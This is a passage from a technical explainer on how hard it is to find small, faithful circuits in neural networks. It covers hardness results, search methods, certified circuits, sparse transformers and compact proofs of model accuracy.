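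| Which neurons are active on one set of inputs but not on another? | Tractable | Open |

The last question is tractable because a researcher can examine each neuron separately. With 10,000 neurons and 200 inputs, this takes 2 million comparisons. The question remains tractable if changing a neuron's value must also affect the output, as Barez and colleagues require of a "blue" neuron. Single neurons that stand for a concept are therefore much easier to find than the smallest set of neurons that work together.

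Testing whether a behaviour survives the removal of any subset of a chosen group of neurons can help show whether the network has backups for that behaviour. For given inputs, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the group, so the test is practical only when the group is small. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets to remove, however large the rest of the network is, and a group of 40 has about a trillion.

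### Explaining a decision by its inputs

A researcher could ask which parts of the input were enough to produce a decision, without looking inside the network. Suppose a single neuron refuses a loan if its total reaches 6. It adds 5 for a past default, 3 for irregular income, 2 for a recent move and 1 for having no savings, and all four apply to one applicant. The past default and the irregular income add up to 8, so they guarantee a refusal whatever the other facts are. Computer scientists call such a set a *sufficient reason*. To find the smallest one here, the researcher can add the weights from largest to smallest until the total reaches 6.

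This method fails for larger networks, where one fact may matter only in combination with others. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is tractable for a single neuron but Sigma-2-complete for multi-layer perceptrons. Even checking a proposed reason for a decision can be hard, whereas checking a circuit for the same decision takes only one run. If an application has 100 yes-or-no answers and the reason uses five, the decision has to stay the same for all 2^95 combinations of the others.

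Adolfi and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that the search remains NP-hard and W[1]-hard for networks with only one hidden layer between the input and the output. Probabilistic approximation fails for these networks too. Explaining decisions by their inputs therefore doesn't avoid the hardness of finding circuits, although it may give explanations that more people can understand.

### Networks that run in a loop

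The networks discussed so far run once from input to output. Some networks, including many models of brains, feed their activity back into themselves and keep running. With 100 on-or-off neurons, such a network can pass through as many as 2^100 states before it repeats one.

This makes even a proposed circuit hard to check. Suppose a looped network has an alarm neuron, and the behaviour to explain is whether the alarm ever turns on from a given starting state. With all the other neurons removed, the alarm stays off forever, so a circuit containing only the alarm neuron is faithful if and only if the alarm never turns on in the full network.

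A looped network can imitate any computer with a fixed amount of memory, so the alarm could depend on the result of a very long computation. Checking the one-neuron circuit is therefore *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. PSPACE includes all of NP and Sigma-2. PSPACE-hard problems might remain intractable even if P equalled NP, which would make the Sigma-2 problems tractable.

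A language model also runs in a loop when it writes text, but people usually limit the length of its answers. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, checking a circuit on a given prompt means running it for at most 1,000 steps, so the search for a small circuit is again in NP.

### From the worst case to trained networks

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites Adolfi and colleagues in calling circuit discovery "computationally intractable in its naive form". That is a fair summary of the worst case, but training might produce networks in which small circuits are easy to find. For example, if many different circuits could produce the same behaviour, a simple search might soon find one, though not necessarily the smallest.

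Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but say the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods often disagree, find circuits that are unfaithful or include unnecessary neurons, and perform very differently from task to task. One would expect these failures if the search were hard in practice, but they could also come from poor methods or too few test prompts. It is difficult to tell which, because measuring how far a method falls short requires knowing the smallest circuit. In a network of 25 neurons, someone could find that circuit by trying all 33 million subsets, but a method that works well there might not work well on larger networks.

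The choice of unit also affects the difficulty. A transformer with 24 layers has 24 MLP blocks. If researchers treat each block as one unit, there are only 16.8 million possible circuits, and a computer could test them all if each run were quick. But each block contains thousands of neurons, so a circuit of blocks leaves most of the mechanism unexplained.

A researcher who wants a circuit made of neurons can use a *SAT solver* for the local search. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each variable makes a logical formula true. In the charity example, each applicant is a variable, and each skill is a condition such as "applicant 4 or applicant 17 or applicant 52". One more condition limits the team to nine people. Solvers take exponential time on some formulas but can solve many that arise in practice, including some with millions of variables.

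The local search is NP-complete, so it always has an efficient translation of this kind. Adolfi and colleagues consider this one of the more practical approaches, though it is unclear how well solvers would work on formulas from large trained networks. The global search probably has no such translation, since one would make Sigma-2 equal to NP. A researcher could still use a solver to find a circuit that works on a few inputs, look for an input on which it fails, add that input to the list and try again, but this could take an enormous number of rounds.

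### What the refuted hypothesis changes

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a conjecture about SAT that had supported some of the claims about small circuits. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, concerns *3-SAT*, in which each condition joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". It holds that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which is, apart from a factor that grows only as a fixed power of the formula's size,

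2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with such an algorithm. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both results have computer-checked proofs.

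The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100 variables, before the constant is included. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, so the algorithm will not speed up any circuit search on a real computer.

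The refutation also doesn't affect the NP-hardness results, the Sigma-2 result or the failure of approximation. These depend on P ≠ NP, which the refutation doesn't contradict, because the new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. Even the claim about shallow networks needs only P ≠ NP, since the charity network has a fixed depth and its smallest circuit is NP-hard to find.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Circuit search could have the same difficulty. Two adjacent layers of 500 neurons each can have 250,000 connections between them. If a translation used one variable for each connection, the 3-SAT algorithm could take far longer than trying all 2^1,000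 sets of neurons.

The results about small circuits lose some support. They still prove that the search is W[1]-hard, but W[1]-hard problems are intractable only if Clique has no FPT algorithm, an assumption written as FPT ≠ W[1]. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that an FPT algorithm for Clique would lead to a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. When ETH seemed safe, this was a strong reason to think that Clique had no FPT algorithm. The argument no longer works now that there is a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT.

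Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, treats FPT ≠ W[1] as an assumption in its own right. The new algorithms don't refute it, because nobody knows how to turn them into an FPT method for Clique. They do give FPT methods for every problem in M[1], a class inside W[1]. FPT ≠ W[1] is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

ETH also gave a more precise limit than FPT ≠ W[1] does. For example, it ruled out any method for Clique whose running time was n^√k times a function of k. FPT ≠ W[1] allows such a method because the power of n still grows with k. For k = 10 and n = 10,000, n^k is 10^40, but n^√k is only about 4.5 × 10^12. So even if FPT ≠ W[1] is true, no widely accepted assumption now implies that finding a clique of ten takes anything like 10^40 steps.

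Researchers have proposed replacements for ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a 1990 hypothesis that rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) for 3-SAT. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it, and many of the limits derived from ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. However, Molter reports only one replacement as implying FPT ≠ W[1]. It is a different hypothesis, about a version of Clique on a grid, and is itself a new assumption about how hard cliques are to find.

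There are still other reasons to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives as one reason to believe P ≠ NP that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT. It gives as a more compelling reason that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP tractable. Similar reasons apply to Clique, since people have long failed to find an FPT algorithm for it, and finding one would give FPT algorithms for every problem in W[1]. But people had also failed for decades to find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, so a long record of failure now seems weaker evidence than it did before October 2026.

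Even if someone found an FPT method for Clique, small circuits might still be impractical to find, because the definition of FPT puts no limit on how fast f(k) grows. If it grew as 2^(2^k), finding a circuit of ten neurons would take more than 10^308 steps, far more than trying every set of ten neurons in a network of 10,000.

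## Methods that keep circuits small

Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, but researchers can often quickly find one that is merely difficult to shrink. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four grades of minimality and shows which search methods reach each one. Another approach is to train the network with so few connections that its circuits are small.

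### Four grades of minimality

Each grade applies to a circuit that is already faithful by whatever test the researcher has chosen.

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful.
- In a *locally minimal* circuit, removing any single component would make it unfaithful.
- In a *subset-minimal* circuit, removing any group of components, of any size, would make it unfaithful.
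- A *cardinally minimal* circuit is the smallest possible, because no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network whose two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. Its six components feed into XOR (written ⊕), which outputs 1 if an odd number of the values it receives are 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
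| v4 and v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v6 | x2 ⊕ x2, which is always 0 |

Equal values cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x2 for every input when each missing component is set to 0.

The whole network is quasi-minimal. Removing v1 changes the output, but removing v6 makes no difference, so the network isn't locally minimal. (Hadad and colleagues use v1 to v5 as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is locally minimal too, since removing any one of the five changes the output.)

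The circuit {v1, v2, v3} outputs x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2. It is locally minimal because removing any one component makes the output wrong. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which gives the right output by itself, so the circuit isn't subset-minimal.

The circuit {v2, v4} is subset-minimal because it outputs x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2 and neither component gives x2 alone. However, the smallest circuit is {v1}.

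Of the 64 possible circuits in this network, 16 are faithful, five are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal. The choice among them affects the explanation's content as well as its length. Someone who saw only {v2, v4} would think the network used x1 to compute its answer, while someone who saw only {v1} would think it did not.

### Search methods

Binary search makes finding a quasi-minimal circuit tractable. The researcher lists the components in some order and removes them from the front of the list. The circuit is faithful with nothing removed and unfaithful with everything removed, so at some point removing one more component must break it. To find such a point, the researcher removes the first half of the list and checks whether the circuit is still faithful. If it is, there is a breaking point in the second half, and otherwise there is one in the first half. Each check halves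 the range, so a network of n components needs about log₂ n checks.

If the search starts from v6 in the XOR network, it removes v6, v5 and v4, and the circuit still works. Removing v3 as well would break it, so the search stops at {v1, v2, v3}. If the search starts from v1, it can't remove anything and returns the whole network. Both results are quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality guarantees little about a circuit's size.

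Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced quasi-minimality, suggest that common pruning methods may partly succeed because quasi-minimal circuits are tractable to find. These methods may be finding circuits that contain something essential along with much that is unnecessary.

A *greedy* search tries removing each component in turn and keeps the removal if the circuit is still faithful. One pass takes n checks. Repeating the passes until nothing more can go guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but may take n + (n − 1) + … + 1 checks, which is roughly n²/2. For a network of 10,000 neurons and one check per second, the most each method could need is:

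| Method | Checks | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 14 | 14 seconds | Ends at a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One greedy pass | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated greedy passes | 50,005,000 | 19 months | Ends at a locally minimal circuit |

More checks don't always produce a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, a greedy search can remove only v6, whatever order it uses, leaving five components when one would be enough.

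A single pass of greedy search is guaranteed to end at a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, the search must have kept some component outside the smaller circuit. But when the search tried removing that component, the remaining circuit still contained the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity it was faithful, so the search would have removed the component instead of keeping it.

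The XOR test isn't monotonic, because {v1} is faithful but {v1, v2} isn't. Hadad and colleagues show that a stricter test can be monotonic. It requires the circuit to match the network for all values of the outside components that a set of inputs can produce. Adding a component to the circuit then only fixes a value that the test already covered. The proof assumes that any mixture of possible activations is itself possible, which may not be true when neurons share inputs.

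With a monotonic test, we can also determine how small a circuit could be. Hadad and colleagues use *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks the network's behaviour. In the charity example, all the applicants who can do bookkeeping form a blocking set, because without them no team has that skill. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest set that does this, called the minimum hitting set, is therefore the smallest circuit.

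Researchers can find a lower bound on circuit size without finding every blocking set. Suppose a search has found {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}. The smallest set that contains at least one component from each, called a minimum hitting set, is {b, d}, so no faithful circuit can have fewer than two components. If {b, d} passes the faithfulness test, it is a smallest circuit and the search is over. If it fails, the researcher looks for more blocking sets, which may raise the lower bound. Computing a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but solvers can often do it in practice.

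Hadad and colleagues tried this on a network of 34 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. They looked for blocking sets among the network's 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, so each image could require thousands of checks. Some of the circuits from a greedy search matched the lower bound exactly, which proved that they were the smallest possible. The greedy search alone could not have proved this. But a network with 10,000 neurons has about 167 billion groups of up to three, so the method would need some way to avoid checking most of them.

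### Certified circuits

A circuit that matches the network on a few images may stop matching it when the images change slightly. Hadad and colleagues compared ordinary greedy search, which tested each removal on three sample images, with a version that certified each removal for every image that differed from a sample by no more than a small set amount in each input value.

There are far too many such images to test individually, so the researchers used a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output across a range of inputs. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differed by more than a set tolerance. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within 2.0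 of the network's. For TaxiNet, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using runway images, the circuit's output had to stay within 0.92 of the network's.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the network | 72 filters | 34 neurons | 8 filters |
| Size of sampled circuit | 16.5 | 12.6 | 5.8 |
| Sampled circuits that held across the region | 46.5% | 19.2% | 9.5% |
| Time to find | 0.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
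| Size of certified circuit | 19.2 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| Certified circuits that held across the region | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to find | 2,971 seconds | 612 seconds | 180 seconds |

Certification made the circuits only slightly larger but much slower to find. On CIFAR-10, finding a certified circuit took about 50 minutes, roughly 13,000 times as long as finding a sampled one.

Widening the region also makes the explanation longer. When Hadad and colleagues made the MNIST region five times as wide, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits held. For TaxiNet, doubling the width raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters, nearly the whole network.

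A circuit's size also depends on which aspect of the network's output it has to match. When MNIST circuits only had to keep the correct digit clearly ahead of the runner-up, sampled circuits needed about five neurons, and 73% of them met this requirement across the region. Certified circuits needed 12 neurons.

All of these networks are tiny, and the verifier limits their size. Current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but transformers remain a major challenge, so this method is still far from certifying a circuit in a large language model.

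### How circuits depend on the data

*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee, about the examples used to find a circuit. A search for a "crocodile" circuit starts with a set of crocodile photographs, and replacing a few of them can change the result. The method makes many random subsets, runs an ordinary circuit search on each, and keeps only the components that turn up consistently.

In the main image experiments, each subset left out every photograph with a probability of 60%, and the researchers kept a component only if the search chose it more than 95% of the time. If p is the probability of leaving out an example and τ is the required consistency, the decision to keep a component is guaranteed to survive r changes to the data, where

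r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, deleting or replacing just one photograph. Raising p to 0.9 would extend it to five changes, but each search would then have only a tenth of the photographs. Even with 1,000 subsets, the whole procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search, because the searches can share most of their computation.

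The certified circuits were smaller than the ordinary ones. In the image network ResNet-101, the best certified circuits kept 34% of the components and classified 95% of images correctly, while the best ordinary circuits kept 70% and classified 83% correctly. Certifying a "digital watch" circuit removed neurons that responded mainly to hands and wrists. In the language model GPT-2 Small, certified circuits for a number-comparison task used 1% of the connections, compared with 4% for ordinary ones, and both got every answer right.

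These accuracy figures don't measure faithfulness, though. The full ResNet-101 got 78% right, so the certified circuits did better than the network they were supposed to explain. On a collection of especially difficult photographs, the network got 7% right and the circuits got 94%. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100%. The results show that the method finds a stable and compact set of components associated with crocodiles, but not that the network uses those components in the same way when it misclassifies a crocodile.

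### Several circuits for one behaviour

A behaviour can have many circuits even when the data is fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Many of these presumably had removable parts, as 11 of the 16 faithful circuits in Hadad and colleagues' example do. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a very different account.

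Méloux and colleagues also looked for ways to interpret each neuron in the circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also started from the other end, with two algorithms for computing XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons.

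As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no trained network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

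Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any one of the 85 circuits is enough to correctly predict the XOR network's output. But in a network with a dangerous behaviour, disabling one circuit may not remove the behaviour, because another circuit could still produce it.

### Training networks with few connections

In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes small circuits unlikely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers with most of the connections missing to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

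They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task well with every component outside it set to its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

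One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

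The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses only nine of them to close strings. The circuit therefore explains nearly all of how the model does this task, but not everything else those components do.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If each open bracket contributes 1, two brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as if it weren't nested, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is good evidence for the explanation because it concerned inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

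These two circuits were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether short rules could describe what individual weights do. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance on new text and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another group's,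 compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training made a clear difference, but even in the best model, about 85% of the sampled weights had no rule that reliably passed.

### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones. They also expect complex behaviours would have extremely large circuits even if the method scaled well. If they are right, sparse training would not solve the problem of long explanations.

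Using a sparse model to explain a dense one can avoid some of the drawbacks of sparse models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and a dense model's at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead factors a trained dense model's weights into sparse parts.

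Dense models may also be less tangled than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder. If this is true of the largest models, researchers could find fairly small circuits in them without retraining them or building a dictionary of features.

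### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Gao and colleagues' search rewards a circuit for being small and for getting the task right, but doesn't directly reward it for working the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But some of these circuits did not match what the models were doing.

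In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. If a search can find a small circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it is partly constructing that circuit by choosing what to remove.

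Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because it refers to Leo. The two people had opposite genders in every example used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did the task well. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% on such sentences. The model must have been using the first name, at least in part, but the search often found circuits that used only the second.

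Drori blames the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes.

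A commenter suggested removing random or deliberately unhelpful combinations of the outside components, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient set of removals. For the same purpose, Hadad and colleagues tested circuits against every value the outside components could take. On MNIST, only 58% of the circuits they found by setting outside neurons to zero passed that test. The circuits they certified against it averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for those found by zeroing, so a stricter test of faithfulness doesn't always make a circuit larger.

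## Proofs about a network that are shorter than checking every input

A small circuit can do well on its task and still work differently from the network it came from. A stricter test of an explanation is to use it in a mathematical proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations of a small network into proofs that the network answers correctly on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. They judged each proof by its length and by how close its guarantee came to the network's true accuracy.

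### From an explanation to a guarantee

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that computes a number, b, from a network's weights. The second is a mathematical argument, written once, that the accuracy of any network of this design is at least its b. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network.

The researchers use the explanation to decide which calculations the program can skip. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program has to assume the worst case for accuracy wherever the explanation leaves something out. A poor explanation therefore lowers the accuracy that the program can guarantee, but the guarantee is still true.

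Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the record of the program's run makes up nearly all of the proof. A computer can quickly check a proof that is short in this sense, but the proof may still contain millions of additions and multiplications, too many for a person to read.

Proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time takes no work, and with enough computing power, anyone can find its exact accuracy by running it on every input. An explanation of the network is useful if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and still guarantees an accuracy well above 0%.

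### A network that picks the largest number

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to try them all, so the researchers could compare each guarantee with the true accuracy. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points. Each was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and on average the networks got 99.92% of all lists right.

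Each network's attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next lower number, and copies what it attends to. In the list above, 50 gets billions of times as much attention as 31. The order of the numbers has a small effect on the output, and so does a direct path that carries the last number around the attention head.

### Three ways to prove it

The *brute-force* proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. This takes about 140 trillion operations.

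A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Gross and colleagues showed, roughly, that if the network gets a set of simpler lists right, it must also get the original list right. Each simpler list keeps the largest number and the last number, where the network gives its answer, and fills the other places using at most one further number from the original. For 12, 50, 31, 20, the simpler lists include 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the three numbers. This is called the *cubic* proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% on average.

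The *sub-cubic* proofs never check all three numbers together. How much attention a number gets depends very little on the last number in the list, so the program can group all the numbers well below the largest and use the worst case for the group. If the network might fail in that worst case, or if another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the network's answer for that list as wrong. Such a proof takes about 2 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

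Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages for five of them, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores simplified to one main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
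| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The best proofs form a *frontier*, on which any shorter proof has a looser guarantee. Among the five proofs in the table, the first three are on the frontier. The last two aren't, because the plain sub-cubic proof gives a tighter guarantee without being longer.

The cubic proof can't rule out errors on about 787,000 lists, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. But it is far more practical than brute force for longer lists. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

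### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues use *unexplained dimensionality* to measure how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of separate values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct.

The brute-force proof uses no structure, so the description has to be a table with a row for each list and a column for each possible answer:

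64^4 × 64 = 2^30, or about 1.07 billion values

The cubic proof splits the network into five much smaller tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, making 12,800 values in all, or 2^14 to the nearest power of two.

Across the strategies, proofs that left more unexplained tended to be longer. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, which seems right. The difference between brute force and the cubic proof is enormous, but the three sub-cubic proofs in the table all have between 2^12 and 2^13 unexplained dimensions, and the longest of them does not leave the most unexplained. The results are good evidence that knowing a network's overall structure shortens a proof, but weaker evidence that each further piece of understanding shortens it more.

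The researchers' incomplete understanding also limited how short the proofs could be. They knew that the attention head copied numbers but had no compact explanation of how its weights did this, so every proof still had to compute the whole copying table.

### Why shorter proofs give looser guarantees

A network gives the right answer when that answer scores higher than every other. The explanation accounts for most of this lead, but many small effects can increase or reduce it. Calculating their combined effect would require checking every list by brute force. A shorter proof instead finds the most that each effect could reduce the lead and adds up those amounts.

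Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and 100 small effects can each change the lead by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1, so the network is almost always right. But all 100 could reduce the lead, by a total of 10, and a proof can't guarantee the answer unless it rules this out.

Some of these worst cases can't even happen together. Suppose two effects both depend on the last number in the list:

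| Last number | First effect | Second effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Large | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is always 1. But a program that takes the worst value from each column gets 1 + (−4) = −3, which would require the last number to be large and small at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of error by moving the average part of one effect into the calculation of the other, so both used the same number. This raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

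Errors grow faster when one calculation feeds into another. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Multiplying the tables first and then simplifying the result to its main pattern produces a small error. Simplifying each table first saves work but leaves an error in each one. When Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

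They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, finding a better proof takes more than computing power, because the explanation may be too long for anyone to understand.

Among proofs of the same kind, more understanding goes with tighter guarantees. When Gross and colleagues simplified the attention scores to one pattern, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks whose scores were close to one pattern. More understanding can seem to make guarantees worse when different kinds of proof are compared, because the shortest proofs use the most understanding and are also the loosest.

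### Choosing between explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. For example, swapping the first two objects and then reversing the whole row has the same effect as a single reordering. Five objects have 120 possible reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine.

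An earlier explanation was that each neuron responds in the same way to certain families of reorderings. Wu and colleagues found this true but incomplete, because it didn't explain how the neurons work together. Their own explanation described an idealised network whose symmetry gives the right answer the same lead on every pair, so one run is enough to measure it. The program then works out how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the lead is 10 and the difference is at most 6, the real network must be right, but if the difference could be 12, the program counts the pair as wrong.

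The earlier explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks tested. The new one took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks didn't work as explained, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in the researchers' understanding.

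A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. The earlier explanation got a guarantee of 0% even though every network contained what it described. Wu and colleagues also accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

### Clock arithmetic

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to transformers that had learned addition modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the MLP in such networks, but not how the MLP computed the outputs from the inputs.

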